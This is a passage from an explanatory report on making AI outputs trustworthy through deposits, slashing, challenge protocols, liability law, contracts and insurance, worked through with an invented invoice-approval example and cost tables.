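| 0.99 | 100 | 1.198 | $119,800 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 2.998 | $299,800 |

The correction is small for a provider that expects to leave within a few weeks. Shang and colleagues put d between 0.92 and 0.98 for one-day rounds, based mainly on how often operators leave EigenLayer, which lets people pledge money already staked on Ethereum as a deposit for other services too. But the exit rates they report, 0.5% to 1.5% a day, imply a d of about 0.985 to 0.995, which would make the multiplier roughly 1.1 to 1.4.

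The correction matters more when a provider sells many small outputs. Suppose the $200 comes from 300 outputs a day, each with its own 1% chance of an audit and its own penalty. The saving per output is 67 cents, so the simple condition requires a stake of $333. But a round now lasts a few minutes, so the provider will almost certainly still be there for the next one. If d is 0.95 per day, the multiplier is about 12.7 and the stake must be about $4,200.

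Shang and colleagues estimate how much more a provider would earn by always cheating than by honest work, with d at 0.95. They get 5.4% to 8.2% for EigenAI, 2.6% to 3.9% for VeriLLM and 1.5% to 2.5% for Sertn, another network of this kind. These estimates probably overstate the danger, because the formula behind them assumes that each stake is exactly at the one-round minimum. Elsewhere in the paper, they put real stakes at 1,000 to 10,000 times the provider's reward, while the stricter condition requires only about 130 times the reward in a network like EigenAI. If both figures are right, operators already stake at least seven times what they need to, and constant cheating would lose money. (The comparison is rough, because the paper defines the reward per query but a round as a day.)

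Taking the whole stake at the first offence would close the gap, since a caught provider would also lose all its future income. Networks avoid this, according to the paper, because one false mismatch would wipe out an honest provider. Instead, the proposed remedy makes three changes:

- The audit rate rises with a suspicion score, based on signs such as unusual response times or disagreement with other providers.
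- The slashed share rises with the estimated probability that the provider is a cheat, from 20% to as much as 50% in the suggested settings.
- The stake stays at risk for 200 rounds after the provider asks to withdraw, although the exposed amount shrinks steadily.

With audit rates like those of deployed networks, the remedy reduces the stake needed by 7% when d is 0.95 and by 43% when d is 0.995. It doesn't always make cheating unprofitable. In a simulation with much higher audit rates, the best steady cheat still earned about 3% more than an honest provider when the base slashing share was 20%, but the profit disappeared at 30%. The paper's comparison includes three simpler fixes, but not a rule that a provider must restore its full stake after every slashing. That rule would keep the penalty at its original size, so the one-round condition would be enough.

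These calculations assume honest auditors who never make mistakes. Suppose that one honest re-run in a hundred fails to match. At an audit rate of 1%, an honest provider would lose only $2 a day on average, but in a network of 1,000 such providers, one of them would lose $20,000 about every ten days.

### Deposits on the truth of an answer

So far, the stake has backed a claim about execution, which a re-run can settle. A stake can also back the claim that the answer is right. Somebody then has to judge the answer, and that person or program may be wrong or dishonest too. Shi and Joo (2025), in *Operator*, propose putting the judges' money at risk as well:

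1. A client publishes a task, with its goal, its data and the permitted ways of doing and checking it.
2. Providers offer to do the task and lock a bond. The network picks the first that qualifies, or one at random.
3. The provider submits an answer with supporting evidence. If nobody objects during a set period, the answer stands and the provider gets its bond back.
4. Anyone who finds an error can post a bond and explain the objection. The network then selects one or more verifiers, who commit to their rulings before revealing them.
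5. The ruling opens another challenge period. If someone disputes it, new verifiers judge the first ones, who can lose their own bonds. This continues until a ruling goes unchallenged.

A challenger could overturn the approval of the $1,700 invoice by pointing to the $1,200 price on the order. A dispute over whether $400 was reasonable for urgent handling would be harder to settle, because one panel might follow the contract's wording and another its purpose. Shi and Joo therefore limit the protocol to tasks on which someone can demonstrate an error at a reasonable cost. They also want each network to publish standards for ambiguous tasks, including whether wording or purpose takes priority.

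### Who checks when errors are rare

Challengers check an answer only if they expect to profit. If checking costs F, the answer is wrong with probability P, and a successful challenger receives the bond B, checking pays when

B > F/P

A more accurate provider has to lock up more money to attract anyone to check its work. With the clerk's review cost of $20 and an error rate of 3%, the bond for each invoice decision has to exceed $667. If a better model lowers the error rate to 0.3%, the bond has to exceed $6,667. A service that decides 10,000 invoices a month, with an invented challenge period of one week, would have about 2,300 bonds locked at any time, totaling about $1.6 million at the higher error rate and $16 million at the lower one.

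Shi and Joo claim that correct behaviour is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing alone. This can't be quite right if checking costs money. If every answer were correct, checkers would lose $20 on each check and stop checking. Providers could then cut corners safely, and errors would increase until checking paid again. With a $2,000 bond, checking pays once about 1% of answers are wrong. A larger bond lowers this error rate but never brings it to zero.

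They propose subsidising some challengers to check answers regardless of expected profit. This would work, and it amounts to a fixed audit rate that someone has to fund. Checking 1% of the month's invoices would cost $2,000. They also expect better AI to strengthen the protocol, because checking will become cheaper and P will approach one. But they use P here for the probability of detecting an error, while in the condition above it is the probability that there is an error to find. Better models may make detection more likely, but they also make errors less likely.

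### Paying people to judge each step

*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) applies deposits to the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. The system splits the reasoning into small steps and sends the simple ones to programs, the hardest to people and the rest to language models. Each auditor sees only part of the reasoning. Auditors first publish a fingerprint of their vote and reveal it later, so nobody can copy another auditor's vote. A step passes if enough auditors approve it, and a weighted count of the steps decides whether the reasoning as a whole passes.

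In the paper's worked example, a human auditor earns 6 units for a correct vote. For a wrong one, the auditor loses 8 units with a probability of between 20% and 50%, depending on reputation. Huang and colleagues assume that honest people get 30% of steps wrong. Even with the highest slashing probability, an honest auditor then earns an average of

0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 8 = 3 units

per step, while one who always votes wrongly loses 4.

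An auditor can also approve every step without reading it. Huang and colleagues say that 70% to 85% of reasoning steps are correct, so this auditor would earn 3 to 4.5 units per step, at least as much as an honest auditor, for no effort. To counter this, Huang and colleagues propose planting steps with known errors. If 85% of the real steps are correct, about 18% of all steps would have to be planted errors for blind approval to pay no more than honest work.

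In a test on 200 annotated examples, the full system judged steps and answers with 72.4% accuracy, compared with 68.7% for a simple majority vote of models. When the researchers flipped 20% of the votes, accuracy fell to 63.4% for the full system and 61.4% for the majority vote. So the system helped a little, but it got more than a quarter of its judgments wrong even with no votes flipped. The profits come from a formula with assumed error rates, so they don't show how auditors would behave with their own money at risk.

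### Rewarding agreement instead of truth

Mira's nodes risk their stake if they keep departing from the consensus, which gives them a financial incentive to agree. But a node can be right and still lose money. If two nodes overlook the contract's $100 cap on urgent-handling fees and a third spots it, the third is the one departing from the consensus.

The usual defence, which Naik also used for his three models, is that the consensus will usually be right if most nodes are right and their errors are independent. Good nodes will then depart from the consensus less often than bad ones.

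Whether the defence works depends on how many errors the nodes share. Suppose three nodes judge yes-or-no claims, each gets 20% wrong, and the majority sets the consensus. The table shows how often a fourth node would disagree with the consensus if it were always right, and if it were as unreliable as the others.

| | Always right | Wrong on 20% of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 10.4% | 26.2% |
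| Half of all errors shared | 13.1% | 12.4% |

When nodes make errors independently, the penalty falls mainly on the unreliable node, as the designers intend. But when half the errors are shared, the perfect node disagrees with the consensus slightly more often than the unreliable one. An operator could then protect its stake better by running the same popular model as everyone else than by running a more accurate one. Operators who switched to the popular model would make the nodes' errors even more similar.

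Huang and colleagues, and Shi and Joo, answer the objection better. A network can plant errors with known answers and score votes on them against the truth, though this works only if the planted errors resemble real ones. Under Operator's rules, a lone dissenter who spots the $100 cap can challenge the majority and win if the next panel reads the contract correctly. That panel could make the same mistake, so Shi and Joo require verifiers to differ in how they reason as well as in who owns them.

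The objection mostly doesn't apply to execution, because honest re-runs of deterministic software have to produce the same result. Agreement is therefore good evidence of honesty, as long as most of the committee isn't colluding.

### When honest providers make mistakes

A stake on the truth of an answer also punishes providers who did exactly what they promised. Return to the provider that can save $200 on a job. Suppose the agreed model gets 3% of jobs wrong, the cheaper one gets 6% wrong, and the network takes 20% of the stake whenever an audit finds a wrong answer. Cheating now raises the chance of a penalty by only 3 percentage points. At an audit rate of 1%, the stake needed to deter it is

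$200 / (0.01 × 0.2 × 0.03) = $3.3 million

which is 33 times as much as before. The honest provider's expected loss is also $200 a job, the same amount that a cheat would save. It would have to add this to its price. In general, if the agreed model has error rate e and the cheaper one e′, the honest provider's expected penalty is

D × e/(e′ − e)

The penalty grows as the two models' error rates get closer. If the cheaper model got 4% wrong instead of 6%, honest work would cost $600 a job in penalties.

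Unlike the execution stake, this kind of penalty gives the provider a reason to find a better model or check its own work, because the provider pays for wrong answers. If the only goal is to stop the provider from swapping models, though, re-runs are far cheaper.

### What Ethereum's agent standard covers

An agent that hires strangers needs to know who they are and how their past work turned out. The Ethereum draft ERC-8004 standardises three registers for this:

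- In the identity register, each agent has a unique token that points to a file describing its services, how to reach it and which forms of assurance it offers.
- The reputation register holds clients' scores for agents, optionally with proof that the client paid.
- The validation register records an agent's request for a named validator to check a piece of work, and the validator's reply as a number from 0 to 100.

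De Rossi and colleagues leave validators' incentives and slashing to other protocols, and they don't specify what a validator checks. A score of 100 might mean that a re-run matched, that secure hardware signed the output, or that a judge liked the answer. The audit rate and the stake size therefore depend on which service the agent chooses.

Reputation scores can be unreliable too. Singh (2026) points out in *What is ERC-8004?* that fake reviews are easy to produce because new accounts are free. He recommends counting only reviews that come from known clients or include proof of payment. An owner can also sell an agent's identity, along with its good reputation.

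According to Singh, whose employer Alchemy sells blockchain infrastructure, the first two registers have run on Ethereum since January 2026 and are now on more than 20 networks. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) counted 386,665 registered identities and 527,270 feedback records, spread very unevenly across networks. BNB Smart Chain had about 62% of the identities but only 2% of the feedback, or roughly one record for every 20 identities. Base, another network, had more than ten records per identity.

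The validation register, which matters most for checking, has barely started. In April, *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) excluded the register because it held too little data. In June, *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found no live version on the networks it studied. Singh reports that by September the developers had withdrawn the register for rework, and teams that needed validation were turning to separate providers.

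AgentChain may be one such provider. Its builders say, in the discussion thread for De Rossi and colleagues' proposal, that they already run a system on Base in which workers lock collateral and anyone can dispute a result. The two sides of a dispute narrow their disagreement to a single step of the computation, and the winner collects both bonds. This is the builders' own description of the system, not a record of settled disputes.

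Counts of identities and reviews can't show whether deposits change behaviour. To judge that, a buyer would want to know how many disputes people have raised on a network, how much stake the losers forfeited and how much clients paid for checks. Shi and Joo report no experiment, and Shang and colleagues study simulated cheats.

### Deterrence and compensation

The invoice company may still lose money when the network catches a provider that swapped models. A swap that doubles the company's error rate costs it $150,000 a month, but the provider loses only $20,000 per detection. Even the full $100,000 stake would cover only two thirds of the month's extra loss, and with EigenLayer the same money may also be backing other services.

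The stake is too small because its size depends on what the provider saves by cheating, not on what the customer loses. At the same audit rate and slashed share, a $5 stake is enough to deter a provider that would save one cent by cheating on a query, but the answer to that query might lead to an $80,000 payment to a fake supplier.

In *EigenAI*'s design, the customer doesn't get the slashed money either, unless it filed the challenge. The network may destroy whatever challengers and verifiers don't receive, or pay it into EigenLayer's treasury. Rewarding challengers helps deterrence, since few people would otherwise bother to file a challenge. Destroying part of the stake can help too, because a provider that expects to be exposed could file the challenge itself from another account and win back the challenger's share, but not the part that was destroyed.

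A network could send slashed deposits to customers, but this would help only the few whose bad outputs it had audited. A penalty large enough to make up for the missed cases can deter cheating even if the network catches only one case in a hundred. Compensating customers, however, requires someone to find each harmful output and establish what it cost, and a network that audits 1% of outputs never checks the other 99%.

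## Assigning the loss by law, contract and insurance

Deposits can deter a provider from cheating, but honest mistakes still get through, and somebody has to bear the cost. By default, that is whoever acted on the wrong answer or was harmed by it. Laws, contracts and insurance can move the cost to someone else, who then has a reason to prevent the errors.

### How liability changes the checking budget

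The checker described earlier catches 80% of the invoice service's errors and flags 725 decisions a month. Assume that it costs $1,000 a month to run and that a review costs $8 instead of the earlier $20, because the checker shows the clerk which line to look at. These figures are also invented. Reviewing the flags then costs $5,800, so the whole check costs $6,800. It prevents $120,000 of losses.

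Suppose the company runs the service for other firms, which bear part of the loss when a decision is wrong. The check pays for itself only if the company's share of the loss is above 6,800 / 120,000, or about 5.7%. A company that expects to bear a smaller share has no financial reason to buy the check, even though it prevents losses worth almost 18 times its cost. If each review cost $20, the threshold would be 12.9%.

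With a better model, the company has to bear a larger share of the loss before the check is worth buying. At an error rate of 0.3%, the same check costs about $5,200 and prevents only $12,000 of losses, so the company has to bear at least 43%.

Catalini and colleagues give the general version. In their model, a company chooses its verification budget B to minimise

C(B) + ℓ(1 − τ)(1 − s(B))L

C(B) is what the company spends on checking, L is the amount of work it gives to AI agents, and s(B) is the share of that work it can verify. τ measures how well the agents do what people intended, and ℓ is how much of the harm they cause the company has to pay for. The company increases its spending until one more dollar of checking saves it one dollar of liability. It therefore spends more on checking when it is liable for more of the harm or gives the agents more work, and less when the agents are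 better at doing what people intended.

Suppose the invoice company can buy as much checking as it likes, and each $6,800 it spends catches 80% of the errors that remain.

| Share of loss the company pays | Monthly spending it chooses | Errors missed | Loss left to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $15,100 | 8 | $0 |
| 50% | $12,200 | 17 | $4,200 |
| 25% | $9,200 | 34 | $12,700 |
| 10% | $5,400 | 84 | $38,000 |
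| 5% | $2,400 | 169 | $80,300 |

If the company bears less than about 2.8% of the loss, it spends nothing on checking. Raising its share from 5% to 25% prevents 135 errors a month, but raising it from half to all changes little. A liability rule can therefore have most of its effect without making the company pay for the whole loss, at least if checking has diminishing returns like these.

### Developer, deployer or professional user

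Three parties could pay for the loss: the developer that trained the model, the deployer that put it into a product, and a professional, such as a doctor, who relied on the answer. So far the deployer has usually paid. Fathom's *The Missing Layer*, which argues for independent verification of AI systems, observes that consumers sue the company whose name is on the product. That company often has little control over the model, and the developer can't see how its customers use the model.

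The standard early example is Air Canada, whose chatbot promised a passenger a discount that the airline later refused to honour. According to Schneier's *AI and Liability* (2026), the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal held the airline as responsible for the chatbot's statements as for the rest of its website. Schneier thinks the same principle should apply to all AI agents, since a company that hired a person to sign contracts in its name would be bound by those contracts.

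Developers have also faced claims. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, Google and Character.AI, which makes a role-playing chatbot, agreed in January 2026 to settle a lawsuit by the mother of a 14-year-old user who died by suicide. The settlement does not show how a court would have ruled.

Which party should pay depends partly on who can prevent the harm. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models a professional who must choose between a safe option, such as an established drug, and a risky one, such as surgery. An AI system recommends one of them. The professional can pay to check the recommendation, and the developer can invest in making the system more accurate, but outsiders cannot observe how much it invests.

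If the professional is liable, she checks whenever the overall benefit justifies the effort. If the developer is liable, she has less reason to check, because the developer pays for errors. But the developer then has a reason to invest in accuracy, which it lacks when the professional is liable. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that professionals should be liable only when their checking is essential. Once models are accurate enough to go unchecked, making developers liable works better.

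Developer liability can also reduce the use of AI. A doctor may foresee that she won't bother to check an AI system if the developer pays for its mistakes, and decide not to use it in order to protect her reputation.

They also find that a better model can increase losses by leading people to stop checking. In the invoice example, suppose the company bears 10% of the loss. At an error rate of 3%, it buys the check, and the check plus the missed errors cost everyone together $36,800 a month. A new model cuts the error rate to 1%. The check would now prevent $40,000 of losses for $5,600, but the company's share of the saving is only $4,000, so it drops the check. All 100 errors then get through and cost everyone together $50,000 a month, $13,200 more than with the old model.

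Conversely, if people get better at spotting the system's errors, the developer pays for fewer of them and may invest less in accuracy. De Chiara and colleagues prove these results for a simplified model and don't test them on real companies, so the results show that liability rules can have these effects but not how often they do.

### Google's search summaries in German courts

Google both develops and deploys AI Overviews, the summaries its search engine generates above the links. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for false statements in the summaries. A publishing business had complained about an overview containing claims that it lured customers into subscription traps and demanded payment from people who had already paid, according to the translation published by PPC Land (2026).

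German law normally treats a search engine as an indirect participant, liable only after being told of an obvious infringement. The editorial headnotes to the LG München I judgment (2026) describe AI overviews as Google's own content, which puts them outside the legal protection for search engines and hosting services. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that the court distinguished overviews from search engines because an overview makes new statements that appear on none of the pages it cites, and because people can manage without overviews but could not use the internet without search engines. The court also rejected the defence that users should check the answer themselves.

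The decision is an interim injunction, which requires Google to stop showing the statements but not to pay damages. The court refused part of the application. Security Management reports that Google called the decision "not yet final" and said it would appeal. Digital Policy Alert's *Germany* lists the injunction as in force.

Other German courts have held AI providers responsible, but not always on the same terms. In September 2025, a Hamburg court ordered Google to remove invented customer complaints about a business from an AI overview. etailment's *Google-KI-Übersicht* (2026) reports that the court attributed the overview directly to Google but didn't make it liable for every error. Google had to act once the business had shown specifically that the statement was false, but it ignored the business's request. Vetrugno sees the German rulings as converging, while the law firm SKW Schwarz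 finds that the Munich ruling and a second decision take different approaches. The Federal Court of Justice may settle some of this in an appeal from a court in Hamm, which based a similar duty on unfair-competition law.

If a company is liable only after a complaint, its cheapest response is a team that handles complaints quickly, and it pays nothing for harm done before the first complaint. Liability from the start gives it a reason to check answers before anyone sees them, or to stop showing answers in areas where they are often wrong.

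The volume of Google's AI summaries makes liability for their errors expensive. Schneier estimates that Google produces 16,000 erroneous summaries a second, based on five trillion searches a year and a 10% error rate. The real number must be lower, because he assumes that every search produces a summary. He thinks most of the errors are harmless, but would welcome a rule that forced Google to make the harmful ones extremely rare.

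### The EU's product liability rules

Product liability gives injured people a claim against the manufacturer. Under strict liability, they don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that a defective product caused the harm. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) extends strict liability to software, including AI systems. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

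A person harmed by an AI system would usually struggle to prove a defect, because the developer has the test results and the logs. The directive tackles this in two ways:

- Once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely.

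The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions, but it needs evidence. A developer that kept its test results and recorded which version ran is better placed than one that didn't, so the rules give developers a reason to keep records even before anyone sues.

The directive won't help the invoice company recover its $500, because it compensates individuals for death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, and excludes purely financial losses and the losses of businesses. A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have presumed fault by AI operators for a broader range of damage, but the EU withdrew it, as De Chiara and colleagues note. For most wrong invoices, memos and forecasts, the contract will matter more than the directive.

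In the United States, it is unclear whether Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, also covers answers that a model generates. De Chiara and colleagues give one argument that it does, which is that the model learned from other people's text, and one that it doesn't, which is that the model produced any false statement itself.

### When a verifier's approval limits liability

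Bills to create independent verification organisations, which would test AI systems against goals set by the government, have advanced in the US states of Virginia and Connecticut, according to Fathom. California's SB 813 and AB 1405, signed in September 2026, also concern independent verifiers. Before paying for an approval under any such law, a company should find out whether it counts in court as a complete defence, as evidence of reasonable care or as neither.

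If a verifier's approval were a complete defence, companies would move towards the level of checking the verifier requires, whether they now check less or more. If that were the $6,800 check from the table, a company that expects to pay 10% of its customers' losses would get the approval and miss 60 errors a month instead of 84. A company that expects to pay half would also switch, because $6,800 is less than it now spends on checks, and it would miss 60 errors instead of 17. If approval were only evidence of care, companies would still have some reason to do more than the minimum.

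De Chiara and colleagues study a related rule under which professionals escape liability if they checked the AI's answer. The rule keeps the developer liable while giving professionals a reason to check. But a court would have to establish whether they did, and their records may not show it.

The verifiers also need scrutiny. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation nonprofit Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that companies have no standard way to vet an evaluator and that independent evaluators have no legal protection. Dave Garland, who invests in property technology, first asks who validated a product and who paid them.

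### What a contract can shift

A buyer and a provider can set their own rules by contract. In a *warranty*, the provider makes a promise about the service, for instance that no more than 3% of decisions will be wrong. In an *indemnity*, the provider promises to cover specified losses or claims by other people. A *cap* limits the total the provider can owe.

Liability caps can remove the incentive to check even when the provider pays a substantial amount. Suppose the invoice service costs its customers $10,000 a month and the contract caps the provider's liability at a year's fees, $120,000. Errors cost $1.8 million a year without the check and $360,000 with it. Both amounts exceed the cap, so the provider owes $120,000 either way and the check saves it nothing. The provider does pay 6.7% of the unchecked losses, more than the 5.7% needed to justify the check, but that threshold applies only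 when its payments fall in proportion to the losses.

A fixed payment for each wrong decision works better. At $50 an error, the check saves the provider $12,000 a month, more than the $6,800 it costs. Any payment above about $28 an error would save enough to cover that cost. The cap would have to be at least $180,000 a year, or the same problem could return.

A warranty also needs an agreed way to count errors, because a small sample can't show whether the true rate is above or below 3%. Before signing, the parties should settle the sample size, who labels the sample and how to treat declined invoices.

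Some providers have offered protection voluntarily. In 2023 Microsoft promised to defend paying customers sued for copyright infringement over material its AI software generated. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can attract customers and commit the company to avoiding infringement, because it would have to pay for any that occurred. The promise covered only copyright, so it wouldn't help a customer whose AI software wrongly approved an invoice. Garland proposes asking any vendor that calls its system validated whether it will underwrite the risk.

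### How insurers price AI errors

An insurer takes on the risk of an uncertain loss for a fixed premium. A company that thinks it is insured against AI errors should read its policies, because a general liability or cyber policy may exclude them or may have been written without them in mind. Fathom reports that insurers tend to avoid covering AI systems because they lack the claims history and independent test data they use for other risks, so cover is unavailable or very expensive.

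Testing can replace part of the missing history. The sample of 200 labelled invoices gave a range of $70,000 to $320,000 for the monthly loss. A sample of 1,500 with 45 errors narrows the range to about $110,000 to $200,000. The customer could then get a lower premium because the insurer is less uncertain, even though the customer's model is no better. But test results go out of date when the provider changes the model, and they don't show how much the rare, expensive errors will cost.

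Insurers have relied on testing to cover at least one AI product. Catalini and colleagues describe a voice agent that ElevenLabs, a company that makes AI voices, launched with insurance in February 2026. ElevenLabs worked with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company to get a certificate called AIUC-1, which involves simulated attacks on the system, and insurers used the resulting risk profile to cover the agent. It will take several years of claims to tell whether they priced the cover correctly.

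Insurance can also undo the effect of liability. If a policy covers every error and the premium is the same with or without a checker, the company has no reason to buy one. The insurer can require the checker or offer a discount larger than its $6,800 monthly cost. The checker would reduce expected claims from $150,000 to $30,000 a month, so the insurer can easily afford the discount. The insurer could also make the company pay the first $50 of each loss, which has the same effect as the $50 payment in the contract.

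### Liability as a service

Catalini and colleagues expect these arrangements to merge into a single product, which they call *Liability-as-a-Service*. A company would sell the completed work together with a promise to pay if it is wrong. They argue that as AI makes the work itself cheap, sellers will compete on how much risk they can afford to take on.

For the invoice service, paying for every error without a checker would add $15 to the cost of each decision. With the checker, the check and the errors it misses add a total of $3.68. A seller with a good checker could therefore charge much less for the same guarantee, and could use each error it pays for as an example to improve the checker. The best argument for combining the two jobs is that a party that sees the errors, pays for them and can change the system has both the information and the incentive to reduce them.

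The price has to depend on the work. If the seller charges the same for simple and disputed invoices, customers will send it the disputed ones. Catalini and colleagues recommend a fee for running the model plus a premium that is higher for tasks that are harder to verify. They expect AI companies either to have their own underwriting units or to partner with insurers, which would supply the money while the AI companies supply the measurements.

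They also acknowledge that it could leave the market to a few firms rich enough to guarantee their work. A seller also has a reason to reject claims if it decides whether its own answers were wrong. Someone independent of the seller needs to decide disputes that the records can't settle.

### Companies that can't pay

A company can't lose more than it has. Suppose an invoice service with no insurance will owe $150,000 for this month's errors, or $30,000 if it buys a $6,800 check. If the service has only $35,000, the check reduces its own loss by $5,000, so it isn't worth the price. The same is true for any company with less than $36,800 at stake, even if the law makes it liable for everything.

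One answer is to make someone else pay the remainder. De Chiara and colleagues cite earlier work by Hay and Spier (2005), which found that it can be desirable to make manufacturers cover the part of the harm that users of their products can't. Another is compulsory insurance, which Catalini and colleagues include among the rules that would raise verification budgets. Insurance encourages checking only if the premium depends on the checks, and it may keep out small companies that insurers can't assess, including both careless ones and good ones that can't prove their quality.

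### Harm with several causes

When many systems contribute to one result, it can be hard to tell whose mistake caused the harm. Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes an agent that divides a task among thousands of others, making the decisions hard to reconstruct. In Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, he and two colleagues propose borrowing from medieval English animal law. Owners would be responsible for their AI systems much as they were for their dogs, with stricter rules for dangerous ones. This avoids having to explain each decision, but a freely copied model may have no owner to hold responsible.

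Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, would instead trace the human choices behind the harm. The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI* lists his five layers: the goal set for the system, its training, its deployment, the user's instructions and the monitoring afterwards. For the $1,700 invoice, a court could ask whether the deployer gave the model the purchase order to compare it with and whether anyone acted on earlier overpayments, without needing to know why the model wrote "approve".

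A commenter on *Principles for product liability with application to AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that strict liability for one party removes the others' reason to take precautions. The commenter would prefer a list of reasonable precautions for each party, with liability for those who skipped a relevant one, but admits that such a list will never be quite right. A company might also do only what is on the list. Signed logs and proofs of which model ran would make either approach easier, because they show where the wrong figure first appeared.

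### Losses that arrive together

Insurance works best when customers have their accidents at different times. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss from an AI error. The insurer expects ten claims a year. If the errors are independent, it will receive more than 20 claims in fewer than one year out of 500, so a reserve of $20 million is nearly always enough. But if all 1,000 companies use the same model and would all fail together, for example after a bad update, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $1 billion. The expected loss is still $10 million a year, but the reserve would cover only 2% of the claims.

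An insurer can limit how many of its customers rely on one model, and cap what it pays for a single event. Catalini and colleagues likewise recommend using models from different lineages to reduce correlated errors. Kim and colleagues found that models from different developers often make the same mistakes, which makes this less effective. For the largest losses, the remaining options are for governments to act as insurer of last resort, as some do for nuclear accidents, or to prevent the harm through regulation.

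### Whether liability can replace regulation

Some American opponents of AI regulation would rather have the courts deal with the harm AI causes. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) agrees that companies should pay for the harm they cause but objects when investors such as Joe Lonsdale use liability as an argument against regulation. He points out that aviation has both, and he doubts that commercial flying would be safe without rules on matters such as design. He also told the Senate in 2023 that litigation can take a decade or more.

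A delay that long weakens the incentive. Suppose victims have a right to full compensation, but only one in ten sues, and payment takes ten years. At 10% interest, $500 paid in ten years is worth $193 today. The company therefore expects each error to cost it about $19, or 3.9% of the loss, which is below the 5.7% that would justify the check.

Senator Josh Hawley, who questioned Marcus at that hearing, had suggested giving everyone harmed by AI a clear right to sue, including in class actions. More victims would then be compensated, and he argued that the threat of a huge lawsuit is powerful by itself. He also worried that companies would end up controlling a new agency meant to supervise them. Marcus says Hawley now supports both liability and regulation.

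Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, wants a federal moratorium on state AI rules, because liability laws that differ between states could burden small developers and judges may lack the technical knowledge to apply them consistently. LawAI replied that he understates both the limits of federal regulation and the advantages of liability. One such advantage is that a liable company can choose the checks that prevent the most harm for the money, whereas a regulator has to decide in advance which checks the company needs.

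For the invoice service, that advantage probably makes liability a better choice than regulation. The customer knows it lost $500, an accountant can usually find the error within a year, and a contract can specify who pays. The case for regulation is stronger when victims don't know that an AI system harmed them, when the harm takes years to appear, or when it exceeds what those responsible could pay. In those cases the company may expect to pay so little that it skips the check unless the law requires one.

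## Comparing the cost of a better model with the cost of checking

Suppose the invoice company bears the whole loss from its errors. It can then compare a better model with a check by adding up four costs: running the model, running the checker, paying a clerk to review what the checker flags, and paying for the errors that get through. For N decisions, the total is

N × [m + v + r(ce + f(1 − e)) + (1 − c)eL]

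Here m is the price of the model per decision, v the price of the checker per decision and r the price of a review. As before, e is the error rate, c the catch rate, f the false alarm rate and L the loss per missed error. Without a checker, v, c and f are zero. The formula assumes that the clerk corrects every error the checker flags.

The present model costs $0.05 a decision and gets 3% wrong. A better model costs $0.25 and halves the error rate. The check is the one from the previous section, with a catch rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%, at $0.10 a decision and $8 a review. All of these figures are invented. For 10,000 decisions a month, they give:

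| | Model | Checker | Reviews | Missed errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present model | $500 | $0 | $0 | $150,000 | $150,500 |
| Better model | $2,500 | $0 | $0 | $75,000 | $77,500 |
| Present model with check | $500 | $1,000 | $5,800 | $30,000 | $37,300 |
| Better model with check | $2,500 | $1,000 | $4,900 | $15,000 | $23,400 |

The check reduces errors more than the upgrade does, because it stops 80% of them while the upgrade prevents 50%. The price of the model hardly matters, because paying five times as much for it adds $2,000 a month, the cost of four missed errors.

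Using both the upgrade and the check is cheapest, though the upgrade saves only $13,900 a month with the check in place, compared with $73,000 without it. The formula leaves out one-off work, such as labelling invoices to test the new model. At the earlier price of $20 a label, labelling 1,500 invoices would cost $30,000, more than two months of the upgrade's savings with the check in place.

### Testing the model and the check together

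In the last row of the table, the check still catches 80% of the better model's errors. If the better model instead removes only errors the check was already catching, the number of errors still falls from 300 to 150, but those 150 include all 60 that the check misses. The total cost is then $38,160, which is $860 more than the present model costs with the same check.

At these prices, the upgrade pays for itself only if the check catches more than about 61% of the better model's errors. To measure that catch rate, the company has to run the better model on labelled invoices and then run the check on the model's mistakes. It can't calculate the rate from the model's error rate and the checker's old catch rate. A sample of 1,500 invoices would contain only about 22 mistakes, too few to reliably distinguish a catch rate of 80% from one of 61%.

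Catch rates do tend to fall as models improve. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models answer problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logic, and then judge one another's answers. The stronger the model that wrote the answers, the smaller the share of its errors that the judges caught. When GPT-4o screened the answers of both Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B, the gap in accuracy between the two shrank by 75.7%. (Some of that is plain arithmetic. In the invoice example the value of the upgrade shrinks by 81% even though the catch rate stays the same.)

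In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) used GPT-4o mini to check school mathematics answers from models of increasing size. It caught 88% of the errors of a model with 0.5 billion parameters but only 45% of those of a model with 14 billion. If the invoice check caught only 45% of the better model's errors, the better model with the check would cost about $49,200 a month, about $12,000 more than the present model with the check. But the larger model in the study is 28 times the size of the smaller one, and an ordinary upgrade may be a much smaller step.

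A stronger checker caught about 95% of errors on harder mathematics, but it flagged 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong. Rajput and his co-authors count this as a failure because their system is supposed to save money, and it sends every flagged question to an expensive model. The figures imply a false alarm rate of about 15%. A check that good would still be worth up to $1.54 a decision to the invoice company, since a review costs $8 and a missed error costs $500.

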